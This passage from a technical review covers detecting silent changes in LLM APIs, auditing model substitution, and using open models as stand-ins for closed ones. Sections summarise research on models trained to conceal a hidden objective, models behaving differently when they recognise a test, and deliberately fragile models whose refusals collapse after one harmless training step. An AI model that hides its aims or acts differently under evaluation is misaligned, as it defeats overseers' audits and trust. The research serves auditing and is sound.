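Several later tests are cheaper or more sensitive, but need more access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities of the first token in the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an hourly version of Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They set a strict threshold and had no independent record of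 what had changed, so the true number could be higher or lower. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model without access to its token probabilities. They look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens of the reply are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. For example, if the model's raw scores for two tied tokens move apart by 0.05, then at a temperature of 0.01 one token becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other. The model used to return each token about half the time, and now it nearly always returns the same one. To find such prompts, the software sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more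 than one reply. To check for a change later, it sends five of them three times each and compares the replies with 50 earlier ones.

In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirms one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a quite different model. The study covered only cheap endpoints. The method requires control of the temperature and a visible first token, which the newest closed models often do not offer, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

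Another group of tests checks whether a provider serves the open-weight model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks one answer from the provider among many from a local copy of the model, usually 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the same model produced them all, the provider's answer should be equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

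*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers differ too, for instance in temperature or default system prompts. Once the tests allowed for such differences, neither the rank test nor Gao and colleagues' test could detect a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The preprint's own test adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that remain improbable. It caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never caught it in one of the other three. The test needs the advertised model's weights, so nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can run it on that model.

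| Test | Needs | On the newest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of answers | Text | Yes, against the model's own earlier answers |
| Probability of the first token | Token probabilities | A few cheaper models, with reasoning off |
| Nearly tied prompts | Low temperature and a visible first token | The same few models |
| Rank test, *API-TAIL* | Weights of the advertised model | No |

The *API-TAIL* result still matters for closed models. The 2025 routing fault affected between 0.8% and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, and text-only tests are worst at detecting partial changes like this. A customer who ran such a test every day would probably have missed most of the fault.

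### A protocol for a changing service

These steps make the experimenter more likely to notice when a provider changes a model, and they make the change less likely to bias the result.

1. Request a dated version of the model where one exists, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, because an undated name may later lead to a different version. Record the date, the settings and every raw answer. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates through its API, so software can check them automatically. Keep the test prompts and results outside the provider's platform. OpenAI, for instance, is closing its own evaluation dashboard on 30 November 2026.
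2. Decide on the prompts, the measures and the analysis before looking at any results.
3. Interleave the conditions. For each prompt, send the requests with and without the add-on within a few minutes of each other, in random order and in separate sessions. A fault then affects both conditions about equally.
4. Send sentinel prompts, a fixed set whose only purpose is to reveal a change. Twenty-five prompts with ten answers each cost at most $3.50 at $0.014 per answer, and less if the answers are short. Compare them with answers collected at the start.
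5. Rerun the main comparison after each announced change of model and each confirmed alarm. For 780 prompts with one answer in each condition, this costs about $22.

A deployer who tests the sentinel answers every day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. That rule is sensible for small changes but too slow for a serious fault.

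The rerun has to include the new model without the add-on. Suppose the old model scored 74% alone and 84% with the corrector, and the new one scores 90% alone and 88% with it. Someone who compared only the two corrected systems would see a 4-point improvement and keep a corrector that lowers the new model's score by 2 points. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs, delay and cost before they switch models. A deployer with an add-on should also measure harmful compliance and wrongful refusals.

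### What outputs cannot certify

Even a perfect experiment of this kind describes only the behaviour it sampled. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than queries. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal computations, and fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Documents about the training data and the company's own tests help the auditor decide what to test. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, and learns little about why a failure happened or whether a repair fixed the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues also suggest ways to give auditors this access without releasing the weights, such as having them work on the company's premises.

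*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, offers some evidence for this view. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned reward models overrate, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know about the aim then had three days to investigate. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team, like anyone deploying a closed model, could only query the model, and it failed. A single team's failure is weak evidence, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the experiment does not show which kind of access made the difference.

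A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that can tell the two apart when asked may not act on the difference. However, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some reason for concern, because the model misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. That experiment required access to the model's internals, and Santos-Grueiro's proof shows that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot rule out such a difference in behaviour.

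### Alignment after a further update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited queries cannot certify that a model will stay aligned after one more training step, because two models can give the same outputs and still respond differently to the same training.

Two models that return the same outputs can respond differently to the same training. Suppose one model has weights 1 and 1, and another has weights 10 and 0.1. Each multiplies its input x by both weights, so both return x. Both then train for one step on the input 1 with the correct answer 0.9, using squared error and a step size of 0.1. The error is 0.1, and the gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight. In the first model, both weights fall to 0.99, and it now returns 0.98x. In the second, the weights become 9.999 and 0, and it returns 0 for every input.

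Bakman and colleagues do the same with the last two layers of a network, whose weights form the matrices W₁ and W₂. They replace these with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A, where A is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the outputs stay the same, but the gradients differ. They show that some A makes the model give a chosen forbidden output to a chosen input after one step, even if the training data has nothing to do with that input. A second theorem extends this to many forbidden outputs at once, in a number that grows with the width of the layer. The proof of the first theorem assumes that:

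- the model returns a number and trains on squared error (Bakman and colleagues say that the argument extends to other losses, but do not prove it);
- the update is a single gradient step on the last two layers, which are linear, while the rest of the network stays fixed;
- the layer between them has at least two units;
- the model makes some error on the update data, and certain vectors computed from the data and the chosen input are neither perpendicular nor parallel.

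The matrix A also depends on the update data and the step size, so the theorem shows that a dangerous twin of a safe model exists for each particular update. It does not show that one model is dangerous under every update, or that ordinary training produces such twins.

Bakman and colleagues also built deliberately fragile language models, trained to refuse harmful requests at first but comply after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table gives the share of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

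| Model | Before the step | After a step on Alpaca | After a step on school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

The fragile models pass the first test as well as the originals do, then fail almost completely after the update. The effect mostly disappears when the update data is very different from the data used to build the fragile models. Bakman and colleagues say in a short summary that the failure persists across step sizes, but in the full paper they report no such effect at the smallest of the three sizes they tried. Unlike the twins in the theorem, these models do not match the originals on every input, so a large enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether anything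 like this arises without deliberate effort.

The theorem is most serious for someone who approves a model once and lets others train it afterwards, such as a regulator or a company that releases weights. A deployer of a closed model never trains it. If the provider trains it further, the deployer can test the new version, and the theorem does not prevent that test from measuring how it behaves.

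A deployer may not need to certify a model. The pharmacy chain needs to know how often its assistant will state a wrong dose. It can draw 3,000 conversations at random from last month's traffic and have a pharmacist check them. If none contains a wrong dose, last month's rate was below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Because the sample comes from real use, this estimate holds even if the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

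The bound applies only while the model, the add-on and the customers stay much the same. It does not cover new attackers, or behaviour triggered by a phrase nobody has typed yet. It is also too weak where a single failure would be very harmful. An assistant that can transfer money and fails once in 1,000 transfers is not safe enough, and a deployer who cannot collect the much larger sample needed to show a lower failure rate should require approval for its transfers.

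## Small open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outsiders who cannot fine-tune a closed model can use an open one as a stand-in. They fine-tune the open model, test the same kind of add-on with it, and treat the result as evidence about the closed model. Several figures in earlier sections come from stand-ins, including the 88% of the gap that proxy-tuning recovered on Llama 2.

### The design

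1. Choose an open model and hide its weights from the method. Software between the two passes on only what the closed API would return. If that API fixes the temperature, rejects prefilled answers and hides the model's reasoning, the software does the same.
2. Build the add-on through this interface, using text alone.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the same model to serve as the matched baseline.
4. Test the untouched model, the model with the add-on and the fine-tuned model on the same new questions, and compute the gap recovered.
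5. Repeat this on larger models from the same family, which gives a size ladder, and then on another family.
6. Apply the add-on to the closed model and measure its gain there.

The stand-in has to be run with the settings available for the closed model, because some results depend on settings that closed APIs no longer offer. Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL, the fixed prompt from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, at different temperatures. At temperature 0, the pretrained Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 out of 10 on first-turn questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Its URIAL answers got worse when the temperature was 1 and improbable tokens were not limited, while the fine-tuned version did about equally well at every setting. An experimenter who tests a pretrained stand-in at temperature 0 could therefore overrate a prompt meant for an API that fixes the temperature at 1.

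### Three jobs for a small model

Small models have three different jobs in this research, and Asawa and colleagues used them for all three.

| Job | What the small model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Takes the closed model's place, so that someone can fine-tune it for comparison | The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that received advice in one test and direct training in another |
| Component | Forms part of the add-on | The Qwen advisers |
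| Development model | Replaces an expensive model while the add-on is being built | GPT-4o mini, before the final test on GPT-5 |

Only the stand-in gives a figure for gap recovered. A development model can itself be closed, and its purpose is to save money.

The gain on a development model is a poor predictor of the gain on the final one. On translation, Asawa and colleagues' adviser helped GPT-5 much less than GPT-4o mini, but on tax returns its gain was 50% larger with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4.1 mini. In software repair, the adviser saved 4.7 steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.4 with Gemini 3 Pro. The saving with Pro is 17% of its 31.7 steps, so the 24.6% that the paper's abstract gives for Pro seems to be Flash's figure.

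Optimised prompts seem to transfer between models less well than advisers do. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran the optimiser GEPA separately on eleven open and closed models, then gave each model the prompts written for the others. The task was to judge whether a statement follows from a passage. A prompt written for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of answers unchanged, so most of these prompts had little effect. By contrast, Sayana and colleagues' instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash helped two other Gemini models. Optimising a prompt again on the final model costs little, so a deployer need not rely on either result.

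These failures are evidence against building an add-on for one model and using it unchanged on another. They are weaker evidence against the stand-in design, where the experimenter transfers a claim about the method and can build a new add-on for each model.

### The argument from the stand-in to the closed model

Suppose an add-on recovers 80% of the gap on an open model. To conclude that it would recover about 80% on a closed one, we have to assume that:

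- the two models have similar alignment before the add-on acts;
- they already give the wanted answers about equally often;
- gap recovered stays the same as models get larger, or changes in a way we can predict;
- it does not depend on the model family;
- hidden reasoning and tools make no difference to it.

An open model that has had alignment training is a better stand-in for a closed model than one that has only been pretrained, although the same change can still have opposite effects on two aligned models.

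In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) gave models forum posts that another user had challenged and recorded how often they declined to respond. Some prompts said that other readers could see the challenge, and others said it was hidden.

| Model | Declined, visible | Declined, hidden | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code | 51.3% | 20.0% | +31.3 |
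| Claude Opus 4.7, direct API | 40.5% | 35.4% | +5.1 |
| Codex | 17.2% | 6.8% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 2.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 0.0% | +3.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B (open) | 23.6% | 65.9% | −42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (open) | 23.7% | 32.4% | −8.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B (open) | 6.2% | 7.1% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

All the closed models declined more often when the challenge was visible, and none of the open ones did. Even gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's own open model, declined less often, so an experimenter who used it as a stand-in for OpenAI's closed models would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

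Zhang and colleagues are cautious about what caused the difference. The open models are also much smaller, and different software classified their answers. Two of them almost never declined, which left little room for a difference. The result therefore doesn't prove that keeping weights closed changes behaviour, but it is a good reason to compare a stand-in's reactions with the closed model's before relying on the stand-in.

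An instruction to refuse everything transferred better between models. Four of the systems took no action at least 99.9% of the time, compared with 93.5% for Claude and 94.2% for Llama. But one open model, given a more selective policy fitted to Claude, kept responding in cases where the policy required refusal.

An experimenter can check whether a stand-in gives good answers as often as the closed model using text alone, by sampling both models and counting. Suppose the closed model follows a rule in 60% of its answers and the stand-in in 10%. If every prompt is equally hard and the scorer is reliable, best-of-4 sampling finds a good answer 97% of the time on the closed model and 34% of the time on the stand-in. The experimenter should compare the models prompt by prompt, because two models with the same average can gain very different amounts from sampling.

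### A ladder with three rungs

Suppose an experimenter tests an adviser on three sizes of one model family, each eight times larger than the last.

| Parameters | Alone | With adviser | Fine-tuned | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 64 | 70 | 80% |
| 8 billion | 50 | 71 | 80 | 70% |
| 64 billion | 60 | 76.5 | 90 | 55% |

Testing only the smallest model would give a figure of 80%. One possible reason for the decline is that fine-tuning can draw on the additional knowledge stored in a larger model, while the adviser stays the same size.

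For a closed model eight times larger than the largest stand-in, a straight line through the three results predicts 43%. If each drop is 5 points larger than the one before (10, 15, then 20), the prediction is 35%. If the decline stops, the prediction is 55%. For a model 64 times larger than the largest stand-in, the three predictions, in the same order, are 31%, 10% and 55%.

Each measurement of gap recovered is also uncertain, with a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points for a 30-point gap and separate sets of about 1,500 questions for each system. The straight-line prediction is therefore 43%, give or take 15 points, one step beyond the ladder, and 31%, give or take 22 points, two steps beyond it. These margins assume that the trend is straight, which is hard to establish from three data points. Since companies seldom publish the size of a closed model, a realistic range is about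 10% to 60%.

The range matters because the experimenter would use it to estimate the missing score. If the adviser raises the closed model's score from 70 to 78, and that gain is 80% of the gap, fine-tuning would have reached 80. If the gain is 35% of the gap, fine-tuning would have reached about 93.

### A real ladder that would have misled

Zhao and colleagues had access to GPT-4-Base, the pretrained model behind GPT-4, through an OpenAI programme for researchers, so they could compare URIAL with official fine-tuning on a closed model as well as on open ones. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and its answers are graded from 1 to 10.

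| Starting model | With URIAL | Fine-tuned version | Shortfall | Shortfall, first question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.83 | 6.53 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 0.09 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 2.11 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 2.34 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4-Base | 6.50 | 8.99 | 2.49 | 1.00 |

In the Llama 2 family, the prompt's shortfall relative to fine-tuning almost disappeared as the model grew. Extending that trend would have led to the wrong prediction for GPT-4, where the prompt fell short by 2.49 points. In the Llama 3 family, the shortfall grew slightly with size. Testing a second family would therefore have helped show that the Llama 2 trend might not hold for GPT-4, whereas testing more sizes within one family might not have.

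The results for the first question alone, in the last column, are less discouraging. The shortfall shrank with size in both families, and GPT-4-Base's lies between those of the two 70-billion-parameter models. Much of the overall shortfall came from the follow-up question, probably because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges.

The official versions are not matched baselines, because their developers trained them on far more than three examples. In a separate experiment on open models, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples as a prompt and as fine-tuning data. With high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning did almost equally well on the first question, but fine-tuning did clearly better on the follow-up.

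Gap recovered differs from shortfall in that calculating it requires the untouched model's score. Zhao and colleagues report that score for two of their models. From their figures, URIAL recovers 11% of the gap to the official version on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 18% on Llama-3.1-8B. On the first question alone, it recovers 31% and 35%. Adding three examples raises these figures to 59% and 77%, but a search chose the examples by their MT-Bench scores, so the improvement is probably overstated.

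### Predicting a method's effect from many models

A model family rarely has more than a few sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, get more data points by combining 77 pretrained models from 21 families. Parameter counts are not comparable across families, so they compare models by their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three combinations of these scores explain about 97% of the variation between models, and the most important one explains nearly 80%.

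They then predict performance on a new task by

accuracy ≈ h / (1 + exp(−(α + β · S)))

where S holds the three combined scores, α and β come from fitting the curve to known results, and h, usually 1, is the highest possible accuracy. To study a method, they fit one curve to the models without it and another to the same models with it. The distance between the curves is the method's predicted gain.

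For example, suppose S is a single number, and the term in brackets is −3 + S without the method and −3 + 1.5 · S with it.

| S | Without the method | With the method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 4 | 73% | 95% | 22 |

The gain rises and then falls, although the method's effect inside the formula keeps growing. An experimenter who had only the first three rows and extrapolated the gains in a straight line would predict 46 points for the fourth, more than twice the true gain.

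Ruan and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with two methods that need no gradients. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains eight worked solutions and the model reasons before answering. Self-consistency adds a majority vote over five such answers. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. The predictions were accurate with and without each method, and much better than predictions from parameter counts or training computation. As models became more capable, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grew much faster than the extra benefit of voting.

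A smaller laboratory could do something similar, since 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. In another experiment, which included closed models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from the results of weaker models.

The work by Ruan and colleagues is the best evidence that gains on small models can predict gains on large ones. Their method also works when a closed model's size is unpublished, because customers can measure its test scores themselves. But the experiment on prompting and voting used only pretrained open models and a task with known answers. To predict gap recovered, an experimenter would need a third curve, for fine-tuned versions, and would have to fine-tune every model in the series. The strongest closed models now score close to the maximum on several of the tests that Ruan and colleagues used,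 so newer tests would have to replace them.

### Model families, hidden reasoning and tools

Two models that give similar answers may still react differently to an add-on. Chlenski and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They first compared how strongly the two models in each pair favoured "true" over "false". They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and compared how far each deletion shifted the two models. They scored each comparison with r², which is 1 if one model's values predict the other's perfectly and 0 if they don't help at all.

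Median agreement between open and closed models was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of deletions. Chance does not explain the lower figure, since shuffled data gave at most about 0.18 and two runs of the same model agreed at 0.91 or better. When both models answered correctly, the effects of deletions agreed more closely than the strength of the answers. Part of the high agreement on answers therefore comes from both models favoring the correct answer.

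GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers (0.84), but changing the system prompt affected them in nearly unrelated ways (0.10 or less). If two closed models from one company react so differently, an open model that gives the same answers as a closed one may also react differently. But these figures concern individual questions. An add-on could help two models equally on average while helping them on different questions, and equal average effects are enough for one model to stand in for the other.

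Some findings do carry over well. *Sightline* (2026) describes a tool that traces whether the data in a prompt influenced a model's output. The tool normally uses the model's internal signals, which closed APIs hide. *Sightline* treated each of four models in turn as closed and ran that model's recorded prompts and answers through the other three. Across the 12 pairs, results from the stand-in's internals differed from results from the model's own by −4.2 to +3.2 points, with an average difference of −0.4.

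Much of this success probably comes from the task, since the second model reads what the first one wrote and doesn't have to predict how it would behave. Chlenski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen was right on 82% of the prompts where one sentence strongly supported its own answer, which made up a third of the total, and on 47% of the rest. Stand-ins are therefore likely to be more useful for correctors and filters, which also read a finished answer, than for prompts, whose effect depends on how the frozen model reacts.

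The software around a closed model can matter as much as the model's family. Zhang and colleagues found that making the challenge visible raised Claude's rate of declining by 5.1 points through the plain API and by 31.3 points inside Claude Code, which adds instructions and tools. A stand-in for a coding agent should therefore run inside a similar agent program. For a closed model that reasons before answering, the stand-in should be an open reasoning model whose reasoning is hidden from the add-on. Chlenski and colleagues could not include Claude or GPT-5 because those models return no token probabilities, so this evidence does not cover the newest closed models.

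### Weak-to-strong search on open and closed models

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested one method on four open models and a closed one, a rare direct comparison. Like proxy-tuning, the method uses the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version, but only to score text that the large model has already written.

The search keeps W unfinished answers. The large model writes K different continuations of each, every one a chunk of L tokens, and the software scores each resulting text y by

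ln S⁺(y|x) − ln S⁻(y|x)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the probabilities that the small tuned and untuned models give to everything written so far. It keeps the W texts with the highest scores and repeats the process until they are complete, then returns the best one.

In the paper's illustration, the prompt asks for a movie review, W and K are both 2, and small models trained to favour praise score the text. The large model produces four continuations from two openings. "Like the fun story" scores 5.1, "liked the nice play" 4.7, "hate the boring plot" 0.8 and "found it too long" 0.4. The software keeps the first two and drops the others, so it uses no compute on finishing a negative review.

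Unfinished text can be scored because S⁺/S⁻ is related to the expected reward. If tuning has reached its ideal solution, the logarithm of S⁺/S⁻ for each token is proportional to the change in the final reward the tuned model can expect, minus its penalty for moving away from the untuned model. The sum of these changes measures how promising the text is so far. This assumes that the small tuned model will finish the answer, but the large model does, so the score is only a guide.

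If L covers the whole answer and W is 1, the method reduces to best-of-K. Since the small models take text as input, the large model can have a different vocabulary and need not return probabilities. However, the large model must be able to continue a partial answer, which the newest Claude and Gemini models don't support.

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and its untuned version to guide models that were already aligned. The figures are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. Best-of-n used the same score and drew as many samples as the search had candidates at each step (16 for the two smaller Llama models and 4 for the others).

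| Frozen model | Alone | Best-of-n | Search | Gain from search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The small models helped larger ones, most of which already had a higher win rate than Zephyr's 13.2%. With a second pair of small models, called Tulu, the gains were 2.9 to 4.7 points on the Llama models and 3.8 on GPT-3.5. With both pairs, the gain on GPT-3.5 fell within the range of gains on the open models.

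On GPT-3.5, best-of-4 alone achieved 3.6 of the 4.1 points, so the search added half a point, which could easily be chance with only 805 prompts. With Tulu, best-of-4 achieved 2.6 of the 3.8. Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens on GPT-3.5, compared with 30 on the Llama models, because an API charges for the whole prompt again at every step. Longer chunks make the search more like best-of-n. Even with 100-token chunks, a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes 20 requests, which would cost about $0.14 at the prices used earlier, compared with $0.056 for best-of-4.

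These gains can't be expressed as gap recovered, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only pretrained models for comparison, not the aligned ones. In the experiments on pretrained models, tuned and untuned versions of the tiny GPT-2 guided the search. On summarising forum posts, the search raised the score from a reward model by 1.97 on GPT-2 Large, 1.50 on GPT-2 XL, 0.96 on Llama-2-7B and 0.87 on Llama-3-8B. The gain more than halved from the weakest model to the strongest, yet Zhou and colleagues report that the search nearly matched direct fine-tuning on this task. The gap recovered can therefore be high even as the gain shrinks, if fine-tuning also adds less.

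### What one closed model can confirm

The GPT-3.5 result confirms that the method works through an API and that the gain did not depend on open weights. It does not show whether the gain would hold on a stronger model, because GPT-3.5's starting score was lower than those of both Llama 3 models and within the range already tested. Deployers usually want to know about a model far above that range.

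A single success is also weak evidence about other closed models. If an add-on helped only 5% of them, a model picked at random would still show a gain 5% of the time. One success therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, only the possibility that the add-on helps fewer than 5% of closed models. Five successes out of five would raise that bound to 55%. The size of the effect can also vary between models, as it did when Aligner-7B corrected GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

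A test on a closed model is more informative if the experimenter first uses the open models to predict a range for the gain and writes it down. If the result falls outside that range, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. A result within the range would support the prediction about the gain, but it would not measure the gap recovered.

### Larger open models

Applying results to a closed model takes less extrapolation when the open stand-in is larger. In Chlenski and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3-70B's answers agreed with GPT-4o's about as closely as GPT-4.1's did (0.85 and 0.84), while answers from the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, agreed poorly with those of all the others.

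Open models can also come close to closed ones in general ability, though usually later. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on an index that combines many tests. Both estimates predate the closed models of 2026. Providers sometimes deprecate a model in less than three months, so even with that lag, a stand-in of equal ability would arrive too late. A stand-in with equal test scores also might not be similarly aligned.

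Large stand-ins need a lot of memory, mainly because of the fine-tuned baseline. Standard full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser state.

| Parameters | Memory | Processors with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 1.1 TB | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 200 |

Training also needs memory for the text it processes. LoRA needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, but if it improves the model less, the baseline is too low and the gap recovered comes out too high. An experimenter can estimate this error by running both kinds of fine-tuning on a smaller model, although the error may change with model size.

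A sensible budget might cover three sizes from each of two model families, with LoRA at every size and full fine-tuning at the smaller ones. If the provider sells fine-tuning for a cheaper closed model, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the experimenter can add that model to the comparison. It has the same developer as the closed model of interest and probably shares much of its alignment training, an advantage no open model has. But a low score for the tuned model could again be due to a poor fine-tuning recipe, as it might have been for GPT-3.5 on Azure.
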